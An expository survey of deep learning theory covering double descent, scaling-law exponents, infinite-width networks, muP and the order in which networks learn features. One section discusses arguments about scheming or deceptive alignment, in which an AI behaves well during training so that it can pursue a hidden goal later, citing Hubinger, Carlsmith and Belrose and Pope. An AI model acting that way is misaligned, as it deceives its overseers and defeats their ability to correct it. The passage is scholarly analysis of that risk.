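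"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" proves a similar result for growing models and reports that tuned penalties also reduce double descent in convolutional networks. The theorem does not extend to all data, because the paper also constructs a non-Gaussian example, with more label noise on some inputs than on others, in which more training data raises the test error even under the best penalty.

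Stopping training early has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, describes double descent as occurring without early stopping or regularization. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), early stopping made the peak less pronounced, and extra data no longer hurt at any model size.

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found no such pattern in image classifiers trained on clean labels. With 10% label noise, wide networks had a strong second descent, but their test error was still higher at the end of training than at the first minimum. In some of the 2019 experiments, it was lower at the end. The linear account of the peak at p = n does not fully explain these curves, because *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that they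 occur both in models with too few parameters to fit the training data and in larger ones.

Double descent occurs mainly in models that fit their training data as closely as they can. Anyone who tunes a regularization penalty or stopping time on held-out data may never see it.

### Benign overfitting

In "benign overfitting", a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts fresh data almost as well as possible. This does not happen with isotropic inputs. At p = 1,000 in the table above, fitting the noise adds only 0.11σ² of variance, but the student misses 90% of the signal.

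Benign overfitting requires features with very unequal variances. Suppose the teacher uses 5 features of variance 1, and the inputs also contain 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.0001. The student has 100 training examples. The strong features vary so much that the shortest exact fit gets their weights nearly right. The weak features let it fit the noise too, because each training input has its own nearly unique pattern in them. A new input matches none of those patterns closely, so the fitted noise hardly affects its prediction. The variance is about σ²(5/100 + 100/10,000) = 0.06σ², and the bias is negligible. Bartlett and colleagues give the general condition in terms of effective dimensions. These depend on how the small eigenvalues of the covariance decay, as Belkin and colleagues explain.

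Large networks can also fit wrong labels and still perform well overall, but the resulting errors are less confined than in the linear example. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* examined inputs close to mislabelled training images and found that the largest networks confidently predicted the wrong label throughout the neighbourhood. Their smoothness therefore made them less accurate there.

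Label noise may be the wrong focus. Wei and colleagues point out that fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. They also show that, in high-dimensional regression, a noisy label is equivalent to a noiseless one that also depends on an extra feature with a tiny variance and a huge weight. A theory that handles teachers with huge weights therefore needs no separate account of noise.

### Predicting the error from training data alone

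Wei and colleagues tested whether linear theory could predict the size of the test error without any test data, which is harder than matching the shape of a curve. They used ResNets, some with random weights and some pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For images from a new dataset, they ran ridge regression on the tangent-kernel features, which are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters.

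They made the predictions with generalized cross-validation, a formula that Craven and Wahba published in 1978:

predicted test error = training error / [(1/n) Σᵢ λ/(λ + sᵢ)]².

Here s₁, …, sₙ are the variances of the training features along their principal directions, padded with zeros if there are fewer than n directions. Ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(λ + sᵢ) of the labels unfitted along direction i, so the bracket is the average fraction left unfitted. If the bracket is small, the model could fit almost any labels, so a low training error is weak evidence of a low test error. The formula corrects for this by dividing the training error by the square of the bracket.

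The isotropic example provides a check on the formula. With 100 examples, 50 features and a vanishing penalty, half of the sᵢ are zero, so the bracket is 0.5 and the formula multiplies the training error by 4. Least squares has an average training error of 0.5σ² here, so the predicted test error is 2σ². The exact test error, including the unavoidable σ², is 2.02σ².

Random matrix theory explains why the formula works. When there are more features than examples, the variances measured on the training set are poor estimates of the true variances v₁, v₂, … along the principal directions. But the errors are systematic. Ridge regression on the sample behaves like ridge regression with the true covariance and a larger penalty κ, which solves

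1 = λ/κ + (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ/(κ + vᵢ).

With 200 isotropic features, 100 examples and no penalty, κ = 1, so the student keeps half of each weight on average, as if there were a penalty. The bracket in the cross-validation formula is approximately λ/κ, so we can estimate κ from a measurable quantity without knowing the true variances. Wei and colleagues prove that the prediction is accurate whenever a particular random matrix law holds. The law holds for Gaussian features and, as with the universality theorems, mathematicians expect it to hold for many others. We cannot verify the law directly on real images, but two of its measurable consequences agreed with each other.

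### How accurate the predictions were

The tests covered Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 and Food-101, with many sample sizes and penalties. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. The formula stayed accurate even when test error was far above training error. It was least accurate for very small penalties.

For regression on these features, bounds based on the length of the weight vector get the trend in test error wrong. Many classical guarantees bound test error by an increasing function of ‖w‖/√n, where w is the fitted weight vector and n is the number of training examples. Such a bound improves with more data only if ‖w‖ grows more slowly than √n. Here it grows faster, because additional images reveal more low-variance directions, along which fitting the labels requires large weights. On CIFAR-100,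 a tenfold increase in data reduces the measured error by about 25%, and cross-validation predicts the same reduction, but the norm-based measure rises by about 47%. A measure that uses only the variances, and ignores how the labels align with the high- and low-variance directions, correctly predicts a reduction on CIFAR-100, but of only 15%.

The features were good enough to make the test interesting. The next table gives the share of test images that each method misclassified. Each method started from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the whole network on the new dataset.

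| Dataset and network | Regression on last layer | Regression on tangent-kernel features | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The predictions are for the squared error of the two regressions, not of the fine-tuned networks. On CIFAR-100, regression on tangent-kernel features comes within 3.1 percentage points of fine-tuning, so a theory of that regression accounts for most of the fine-tuned network's performance. But most of that performance comes from the features produced by pretraining, which linear theory takes as given. The theory can measure how well these features suit a task, but it does not explain how gradient descent on ImageNet produced them.

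### From eigenvalues to scaling laws

The test error of many networks falls as a power of the amount of training data, a regularity known as a "scaling law". Linear theory derives such laws from the covariance of the features. Number the principal directions from largest variance to smallest. The signal in direction i is its variance times the square of the teacher's weight along it, or the contribution that this direction makes to the variance of the labels. With little noise and a well-tuned penalty, n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n directions, and the error is the signal in the rest. If the signal in direction i falls as i^−(1+a), then

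error ≈ Σ_{i>n} i^−(1+a) ≈ n^−a / a.

For a = 0.3, ten times as much data halves the error, since 10^−0.3 = 0.50. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 2,150 times as much data.

Wei and colleagues estimated a from training data and compared it with the exponent they measured for ridge regression at the best penalty:

| Dataset and network | Random weights: predicted | Measured | Pretrained: predicted | Measured |
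|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.195 | 0.166 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | – | – | 0.087 | 0.099 |

Every prediction in the table is within 18% of the measured exponent. On CIFAR-100, doubling the data reduces the error by 1% with features from a random network and by 8% with features from a pretrained one. Pretraining helps because it puts more of the signal into the high-variance directions. It does not compress the images into fewer dimensions, since the variances of the pretrained features decay more slowly than those of the random features.

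The exponent changes if the student learns fewer than n directions. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, analyse very wide networks trained with substantial noise. If the variances fall as i^−(1+c), such a network learns only about n^(1/(1+c)) directions, so the error falls as n^(−a/(1+c)). With a = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the exponent drops from 0.3 to 0.2. Peraza Coppola et al. also add weak nonlinear effects to the model and find that these matter less as data grows, provided the signal decays fast enough.

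*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) shows that when inputs with power-law variances pass through a random layer and a nonlinear function, the resulting features have the same exponent. It adds that scaling depends on the target, the learning algorithm and feature learning as well as the covariance.

### Features that improve with more data

The successful exponent predictions are for regression on fixed features, and a network trained in the usual way can improve faster with more data. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compared the two methods on telling dogs from horses in synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The test error of a normally trained convolutional network fell as a power of the number of training images, with an exponent of 0.307. The exponent was 0.185 for regression on the same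 network's tangent-kernel features at the start of training, and 0.213 for regression with the tangent kernel of the infinitely wide network. A hundredfold increase in data would therefore leave 24% of the original errors for the trained network, 43% for regression on the finite network's features and 37% for the infinite-width version. The trained network kept its advantage across changes to the learning rate and other training settings.

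Vyas and colleagues trained the network on a fixed number of images, froze the resulting tangent kernel and used it for regression on larger datasets. Even with these learned features, the kernel's test error scaled with dataset size at a worse exponent than the network's. Training the network on more images before extracting the kernel improved the kernel. More data therefore also gives the network better features, an effect that a calculation based on a single set of eigenvalues leaves out.

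In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) include feature learning in a solvable model, a two-layer linear network on top of fixed features. Training can strengthen the useful features. Each training step uses fresh examples, so the training time t also measures the amount of data. Without feature learning, the error falls as t^−b, where b is larger for easier tasks. When b is less than 1, feature learning raises the exponent to 2b/(1 + b).

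To derive the new exponent, suppose that the error falls as t^−χ. In the model, the useful features then grow fast enough that t steps are as effective as about t^(2−χ) steps with fixed features, which would reduce the error as t^(−b(2−χ)). The two expressions agree only if χ = b(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.3, the exponent rises from 0.3 to 0.46, so training ten times longer cuts the error by 65% instead of 50%. For b above 1, feature learning can reduce the error but leaves the exponent unchanged. Real image tasks seem to belong to the harder group, with b below 1. A task is in this group exactly when the teacher's weight vector is infinitely long, and Wei and colleagues found that it is effectively infinite for real images.

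Bordelon and colleagues tested the new exponent on nonlinear networks. It matched the learning curves for artificial functions on a circle and for a million generated images of handwritten digits. On five million CIFAR-like images, the network followed the prediction at first and then improved faster. In the model, a network can reweight its initial features but not build new ones, which may be why it underestimated the improvement.

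### Exponents for language models

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends the eigenvalue calculation to text. If the signal falls as i^−μ and the variances fall as i^−ν, the exponent for the amount of data is (μ − 1)/ν, the same as for noisy regression above. The theorem assumes that a language model's error in each direction behaves as it does in kernel ridge regression. Given the results on images, that assumption needs separate evidence.

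Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, avoid fixed features altogether. They argue that more text mainly lets a model use a longer stretch of context. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The correlation between tokens that are m positions apart falls roughly as m^−c. In a training set of P tokens, sampling noise in the measured correlations is about P^−1/2, so the model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2c)). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous m, falls towards its limit as m^−g. Substituting the longest usable distance for m gives

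excess loss ≈ P^(−g/(2c)).

None of the formula's parameters are fitted to the learning curve. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, g = 0.265 and c = 0.94, which gives 0.141 ± 0.025. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainty on all 8 points of the WikiText curve and on up to 10 of the first 12 points for TinyStories. The learning curves for different context lengths also collapsed onto a single curve after rescaling, as the theory predicts.

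Like the Gaussian models, this theory uses correlations between pairs of variables, but it also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its range well. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods and shallow networks to fail at this, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length. In their transformers, the error within the usable range fell faster than the overall loss, as the theory requires.

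The prediction depends partly on trained networks, because counting word sequences cannot give reliable values of g for long contexts. Instead, g was estimated from the losses of the best-trained models in the experiments, although several other architectures gave consistent values. The experiments reached a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. It is unknown whether the formula holds at that scale.

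## What do infinitely wide networks reveal about trained ones?

A network's width is the number of units in each hidden layer. Very wide networks are easier to analyse because each unit adds up so many random terms that, by the central limit theorem, the sum is approximately Gaussian. The randomness comes from the initial weights, so the inputs can be anything, including photographs. Depending on how the theorist scales the output, the infinite-width limit is either a linear model with fixed features or a network whose features change during training.

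### Random wide networks are Gaussian processes

A network with one hidden layer of n units computes

f(x) = b + Σⱼ aⱼφ(hⱼ(x)),

where hⱼ(x) is the weighted sum of inputs that enters unit j, and φ is the activation function. Before training, the weights are independent random draws with mean zero, and each aⱼ has variance σ_w²/n. The n terms of the sum are then independent and have the same distribution, so f(x) becomes Gaussian as n grows. The outputs for several inputs become jointly Gaussian for the same reason. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′.

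Radford Neal noted this in 1994 for one hidden layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep networks by applying the argument one layer at a time. With d inputs and bias variance σ_b², the covariances follow a recursion:

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d,

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)].

Here u and u′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their variances and covariance come from the previous layer's kernel Kˡ⁻¹. Lee and colleagues take the layer widths to infinity one at a time, while Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, take them to infinity together.

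*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the expectation for ReLU. With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the variance stays the same from layer to layer, and a correlation of cos θ between two inputs becomes [sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ]/π at the next layer. The correlation between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a very deep random network of this kind, almost any two inputs end up with a correlation close to 1.

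A Gaussian process can make predictions without training any weights. It starts with the distribution over random functions and uses Bayesian inference to update it on the training labels. Its mean prediction is the same as that of kernel ridge regression with kernel K. Lee and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best Gaussian process often beat fully connected networks trained in the usual way, and as the trained networks got wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process. But fully connected networks are a weak baseline on photographs, where convolutional networks do much better.

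The recursion does not use the labels, so the network's internal representations do not depend on what it is learning to predict (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026, *Lecture notes*). The limit also holds the size of the training set fixed while the width grows, whereas in modern networks the two are usually comparable. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, considers this mismatch a notable limitation.

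### Gradient descent with a fixed kernel

The neural tangent kernel describes how a network's output changes during training. For the squared-error loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², a gradient step with learning rate η changes the parameters by

Δθ = −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ).

To first order in Δθ, the output at any input x changes by

Δf(x) = ∇f(x)·Δθ = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) is the neural tangent kernel. If x resembles a training input xᵢ according to K, an error at xᵢ also corrects the output at x.

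This holds for small steps in any network, but the gradients, and therefore K, normally change as the parameters move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in fully connected networks with smooth activations, K approaches a fixed function as the width grows and, in the limit, stays constant during training. This makes the learning equation linear. The error along a principal direction of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 takes 100 times as long to learn as one with eigenvalue 1. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason for early stopping, since the slow directions may contain mostly noise.

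### Why the output scale determines whether features change

Suppose a network computes f(x) = s Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x), with n hidden units and initial weights of size about 1. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is about s. The kernel sums roughly n products of two such derivatives, so it is about s²n. Changing the output by about 1 therefore requires the learning rate times the number of steps to be about 1/(s²n). Each weight then moves by about s × 1/(s²n) = 1/(sn).

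With 10,000 units and s = n^−1/2 = 0.01, each weight moves by about 0.01. The movements are coordinated, so together they change the output by 1. But in this case, called the lazy regime, each unit responds to an input almost exactly as it did before training. With s = 1/n = 0.0001, each weight has to move by about 1, as large as its initial value. The hidden units then respond differently to the same inputs, so the network learns features even at infinite width.

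A finite network can be in either regime. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a student network with 200 hidden units learns from a teacher with three. The student's weight vectors grew and clustered around the teacher's directions when the output multiplier was 0.1, but they barely moved when it was 30, even though the loss fell.

Lazy networks can need far more data than networks that learn features. Suppose the inputs are 100 independent Gaussian variables and the label is a cubic function of the input's component along a single direction. A kernel that treats all directions alike has to estimate about 172,000 independent cubic terms. A network that first finds the right direction has a much easier problem, because the direction has only 100 coordinates. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that networks with feature learning need fewer examples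 than kernel methods on targets like this. On images, Vyas and colleagues found that a trained convolutional network improved faster with more data than its infinite-width kernel. The lazy approximation may work better for fine-tuning, which starts from features learned in pretraining. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are close to linear in their parameters during fine-tuning.

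### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Engineers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, largely by trial and error, which is too expensive for the biggest models. Settings tuned on a small model often fail on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that the best learning rate for an ordinary image classifier shifted about tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192.

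They illustrate the problem using the network f(x) = (v·u)x, where u and v each have n entries. Standard initialization gives the entries of u variance 1 and those of v variance 1/n. A gradient step adds cu to v and cv to u, where c depends on the data. The new product v·u then contains the term c(u·u), which is about cn, so the output grows without limit as the network gets wider. Dividing every learning rate by n would prevent this, but u would then hardly change.

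The maximal update parameterization, or μP, scales each layer separately. In this example, it gives the entries of v variance 1/n², divides v's learning rate by n and multiplies u's by n. The two main changes to the product are then c(u·u)/n and cn(v·v), both about c at every width. μP extends the 1/n output scaling to deep networks, so that every layer learns at a rate independent of width.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 13 million parameters and copied its settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. Test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Training diverged when the settings were copied without μP. They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. This tuning took 7% of the compute needed to train the large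 model. Validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they retrained GPT-3 with its original settings. But the retrained baseline mistakenly used a different form of attention and also ran at lower numerical precision, so μP may not account for the whole improvement.

The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls μP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models with published training recipes have used versions of it. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that in a simple case, a deep linear network with μP, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as the width grows.

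### Why the transfer works

The derivation of μP may not explain its success. It assumes that a layer's weight updates line up with its inputs better than its initial weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the width. Kosson and colleagues measured this factor in LLaMA-style language models and found that it soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, μP's rule makes the updates in wide networks too small. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, corrects this if the shrinkage per step is the same at every width. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could largely replace it with a stronger warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually.

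Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that μP makes to a standard transformer. Almost all the benefit came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. But Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, gained nothing from tuning the embedding layer separately. They fitted a formula for the learning rate to experiments on smaller models, then used it to train models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Both models did better on knowledge tests than models with settings transferred by μP. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) still describes reliable transfer as an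 open problem for such models with more than about 128 experts.

Even where the learning rate transfers across widths, it still depends on training length and the dataset. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the best rate falls as training gets longer. The small model should also train on the same dataset as the large one, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls the method's most significant limitation. When *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) transferred a rate from small CIFAR images to ImageNet, μP matched a rival method on three networks but did much worse on a deeper one.

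Keeping the best learning rate stable across model sizes does not guarantee a better model. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) found that, across models of user behaviour with 10 million to 500 million parameters, the best rate varied twofold with μP and fivefold with the default setup, yet the default setup had lower loss at every size. μP is good evidence that infinite-width theory can suggest useful rules, but weaker evidence that it describes most of training.

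### Does training resemble random sampling?

Many functions fit any training set, and most of them fail on new data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, finds each of these functions about as often as random sampling would. Random sampling here means drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the networks that fit the training set perfectly. The share of these networks that compute a given function is that function's posterior probability. Sampling would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the probabilities with Gaussian processes. They then trained networks from many random starting points and counted how often each function appeared.

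Mingard and colleagues identified a function by its labels on a small test set, typically 100 images, after training networks on 10,000 other images from a two-class version of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. How often SGD found a function correlated strongly with the function's posterior probability, and the posterior strongly favoured functions that were simple and made few errors. They concluded that networks generalize mainly because simple functions correspond to more of the possible weight settings, not because of anything special about SGD. The optimizer and settings such as batch size had smaller effects.

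The experiment mostly compares functions that training finds fairly often. The Gaussian process also does not learn features, so agreement on easy image tasks may not carry over to tasks where a network has to learn new ones.

### From image labels to an agent's goals

Some writers on AI alignment use similar reasoning about "scheming" or "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system behaves well during training to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger (2022), in *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?*, asks which kind of model a bias towards simplicity would favour. A model that directly values what people want must represent a complicated goal, whereas a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, even a very simple one, and work out that it should behave well in training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives more weight to a loose counting argument that scheming deserves substantial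 probability because many possible goals would motivate it, unless there is a reason why training would avoid it. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if they produce goal-directed AI systems that understand their situation. But Carlsmith doubts that simplicity matters much, because a capable model already represents human concepts and may need little extra information to make one of them its goal.

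Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks cannot generalize. In the Mingard experiment, there are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 test images with two classes, and only a fraction of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of them get at least 90 images right. If every labelling were equally likely, trained networks would almost never reach 90% accuracy, yet on these tasks they routinely do. Hubinger replied that the count should be over programs or parameter settings, not functions. Simple functions then get most of the weight, so the count no longer predicts that networks fail to generalize.

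With this reply, counting can still work in principle, but the answer depends on how complex the goals are. Suppose that each extra bit of complexity halves a goal's probability, and that 1,000 different goals would lead to scheming. If each is as simple as the intended goal, scheming is 1,000 times as likely as the intended goal. If each needs 10 more bits, the two are about equally likely, and with 20 more bits scheming has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent. A goal that is simple to state in words may also not be simple for a network. One commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* argues that simplicity should be measured by the size of the circuit needed to compute a function, not the length of its shortest description.

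The Mingard experiment also could not distinguish a schemer from an aligned model, because it treats two networks as the same function if they give the same answers on test data that resembles the training data. A successful schemer would match an aligned model on such data and differ only when it could gain from misbehaving. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training could set to one of many alternatives. A defender of the counting argument can answer that the argument requires only patterns of behaviour, since a system that reliably seeks power is dangerous however its weights represent that aim. But the count then has to cover whole patterns of behaviour, which are much harder to enumerate than goals.

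It is also uncertain how far SGD follows the posterior outside small tasks. In the comments on the same post, one reader argues that SGD finds simple solutions first because they take up more of parameter space. Others reply that the theory behind this concerns Bayesian learning, not SGD. One of them expects that posterior probabilities govern much of what SGD does, but says this still has to be shown. Agents complicate the question further because developers usually train them from a pretrained language model. The relevant starting distribution is then whatever pretraining produced, not the random Gaussian weights in the Mingard experiment.

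Real training may be far from a limit even when that limit describes Bayesian learning correctly. The post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* examines a network with 256 parameters that learns to output zero for every input. Singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function, predicts how much of parameter space fits the data well. Its measure of effective complexity for this network is 64 with unlimited data, but much lower with realistic amounts. The post estimates that getting close to 64 would take an astronomical number of examples.

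## Can linear models tell what a network learns, and in what order?

Deep linear networks can describe how a network's features form because training changes all their layers, whereas the kernel models of the lazy regime hold the features fixed. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training dynamics of deep linear networks exactly under certain conditions. The solution gives the order in which a network learns the regularities in its data.

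### One mode at a time

A linear network with one hidden layer computes W₂W₁x. With squared loss, training depends on the data only through the covariance of the inputs and the correlations between inputs and outputs. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so only the input-output correlations matter. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into modes, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with strength s.

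For each mode, the network has a weight a from the input pattern to the hidden layer and a weight b from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The product u = ab is the strength learned so far, and the remaining error is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

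τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. It then accelerates and levels off as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)],

which reaches s/2 at time

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at 1.04τ and a mode of strength 1 at 3.45τ. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its final strength.

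With whitened inputs, ordinary linear regression learns all modes at the same time. Each mode has a single weight w that follows τ dw/dt = s − w, so a mode that starts at zero is half learned at 0.69τ, whatever the value of s. The two-layer network learns modes in order because it multiplies weights. A mode's learning speed in this network depends on how strongly its input pattern predicts the outputs, whereas in kernel regression it depends on the eigenvalues of the kernel and not on the labels.

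A small example shows what the modes can mean. Suppose a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with a separate input for each. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. The decomposition gives four modes:

| Mode | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four items | √7 = 2.65 | 1.49τ |
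| Animals versus plants | √3 = 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

The network first learns what the items have in common, then separates animals from plants, and finally separates the items within each group. Before this last step, it gives the canary and the salmon similar scores for both flying and swimming. A network with only two hidden units never reaches the last step, because it can learn only as many modes as it has hidden units. Saxe and colleagues show that training ends with the strongest ones.

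More layers make the transitions sharper. With L weight matrices that start in balance, the equation becomes

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u).

At u = 0.001, a mode grows about 16 times more slowly with four matrices than with two, but it grows very fast once u is large enough. Nonlinear networks can also plateau for a long time and then improve suddenly.

### Does the order hold in nonlinear networks?

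The exact solution requires whitened inputs and small initial weights that are already aligned with the modes, so that the modes do not compete for hidden units. Saxe and colleagues tested what happens without this alignment by simulating linear networks with small random weights. The learning curves stayed close to the exact solution, though competition between modes delayed learning somewhat.

Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with tanh units on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree of categories, like a larger version of the animals and plants. It learned the modes in the same order as the linear one and at similar times, but they caution that this agreement probably depends on the problem. A tanh unit is almost linear while its input is small, so the theory should describe the start of training better than the end.

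This order resembles how young children learn broad categories before narrow ones. Psychologists had long modelled this development with deep nonlinear networks. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), Saxe and colleagues later showed that deep linear networks reproduce much of it qualitatively, including temporary mistakes about the properties of items. Explaining these patterns therefore doesn't require the nonlinear functions in the earlier models.

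To predict the order in which a real network learns, a theorist has to know the training procedure as well as the data. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same equations to a simplified language model and finds that all the modes develop at the same time under a suitably weighted squared loss. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen the bias toward a few strong modes, including smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier training steps and a penalty on large weights.

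### Means first, then covariances

Natural images are not whitened, and their classes do not come from a simple tree. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) conjectures a more general ordering, in which a classifier first uses the mean of each class, then the covariances, and only later the higher-order statistics, which describe how three or more features vary together.

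They derive this order for a single neuron with output σ(w·x). If the inputs have mean zero overall and the weights start near zero, the output at first hardly depends on the input, and the gradient is proportional to E[yx], which points along the difference between the class means. As the weights grow, the covariances start to affect the gradient through a term with E[xxᵀ]w. A later term contains products of four features.

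The second stage can improve accuracy considerably. Suppose two Gaussian classes have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two features have variances 1 and 9 within each class. A classifier that uses only the means weights the features equally and has accuracy Φ(2/√10), or 73.6%. One that also uses the variances gives the second feature a ninth as much weight as the first, which raises accuracy to 85.4%.

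Refinetti and colleagues solve an example in which the classes are two rectangles, and the means and covariances do not give the best boundary. The higher-order term turns the boundary towards the correct one. The boundary is a straight line throughout, so this is another linear classifier for which Gaussian universality fails.

### Gaussian clones of photographs

Refinetti and colleagues tested the conjecture on deep networks by building "clones" of CIFAR-10, artificial datasets that reproduce some of its statistics. The simplest clone with realistic covariances draws each class from a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance. A second uses images from ten Wasserstein GANs, one for each class, which match the real means and covariances and also capture some higher-order structure. A third, cifar5m, contains more realistic images from a diffusion model.

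Copies of a ResNet-18 with the same initial weights were trained, one on CIFAR-10 and one on each synthetic clone of it, and all were tested on real CIFAR-10 images. As long as a network uses only means and covariances, training on the Gaussian clone should work as well as training on the photographs. The Gaussian clone matched the real data for about 50 training steps, the GAN clone for about 1,000, and cifar5m for about 2,000.

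Networks with several other designs also moved away from the clones in this order, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. A ResNet that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet did too, even though those weights were large and strongly correlated, unlike the small random weights in the derivation.

The purely Gaussian stage was very short, however. At 128 images per step, 50 steps cover 6,400 images, about an eighth of one pass through the training set. The standard training schedule had 200 passes, or roughly 78,000 steps. We can therefore learn a lot from the Gaussian clone about how training begins, but very little about the finished network.

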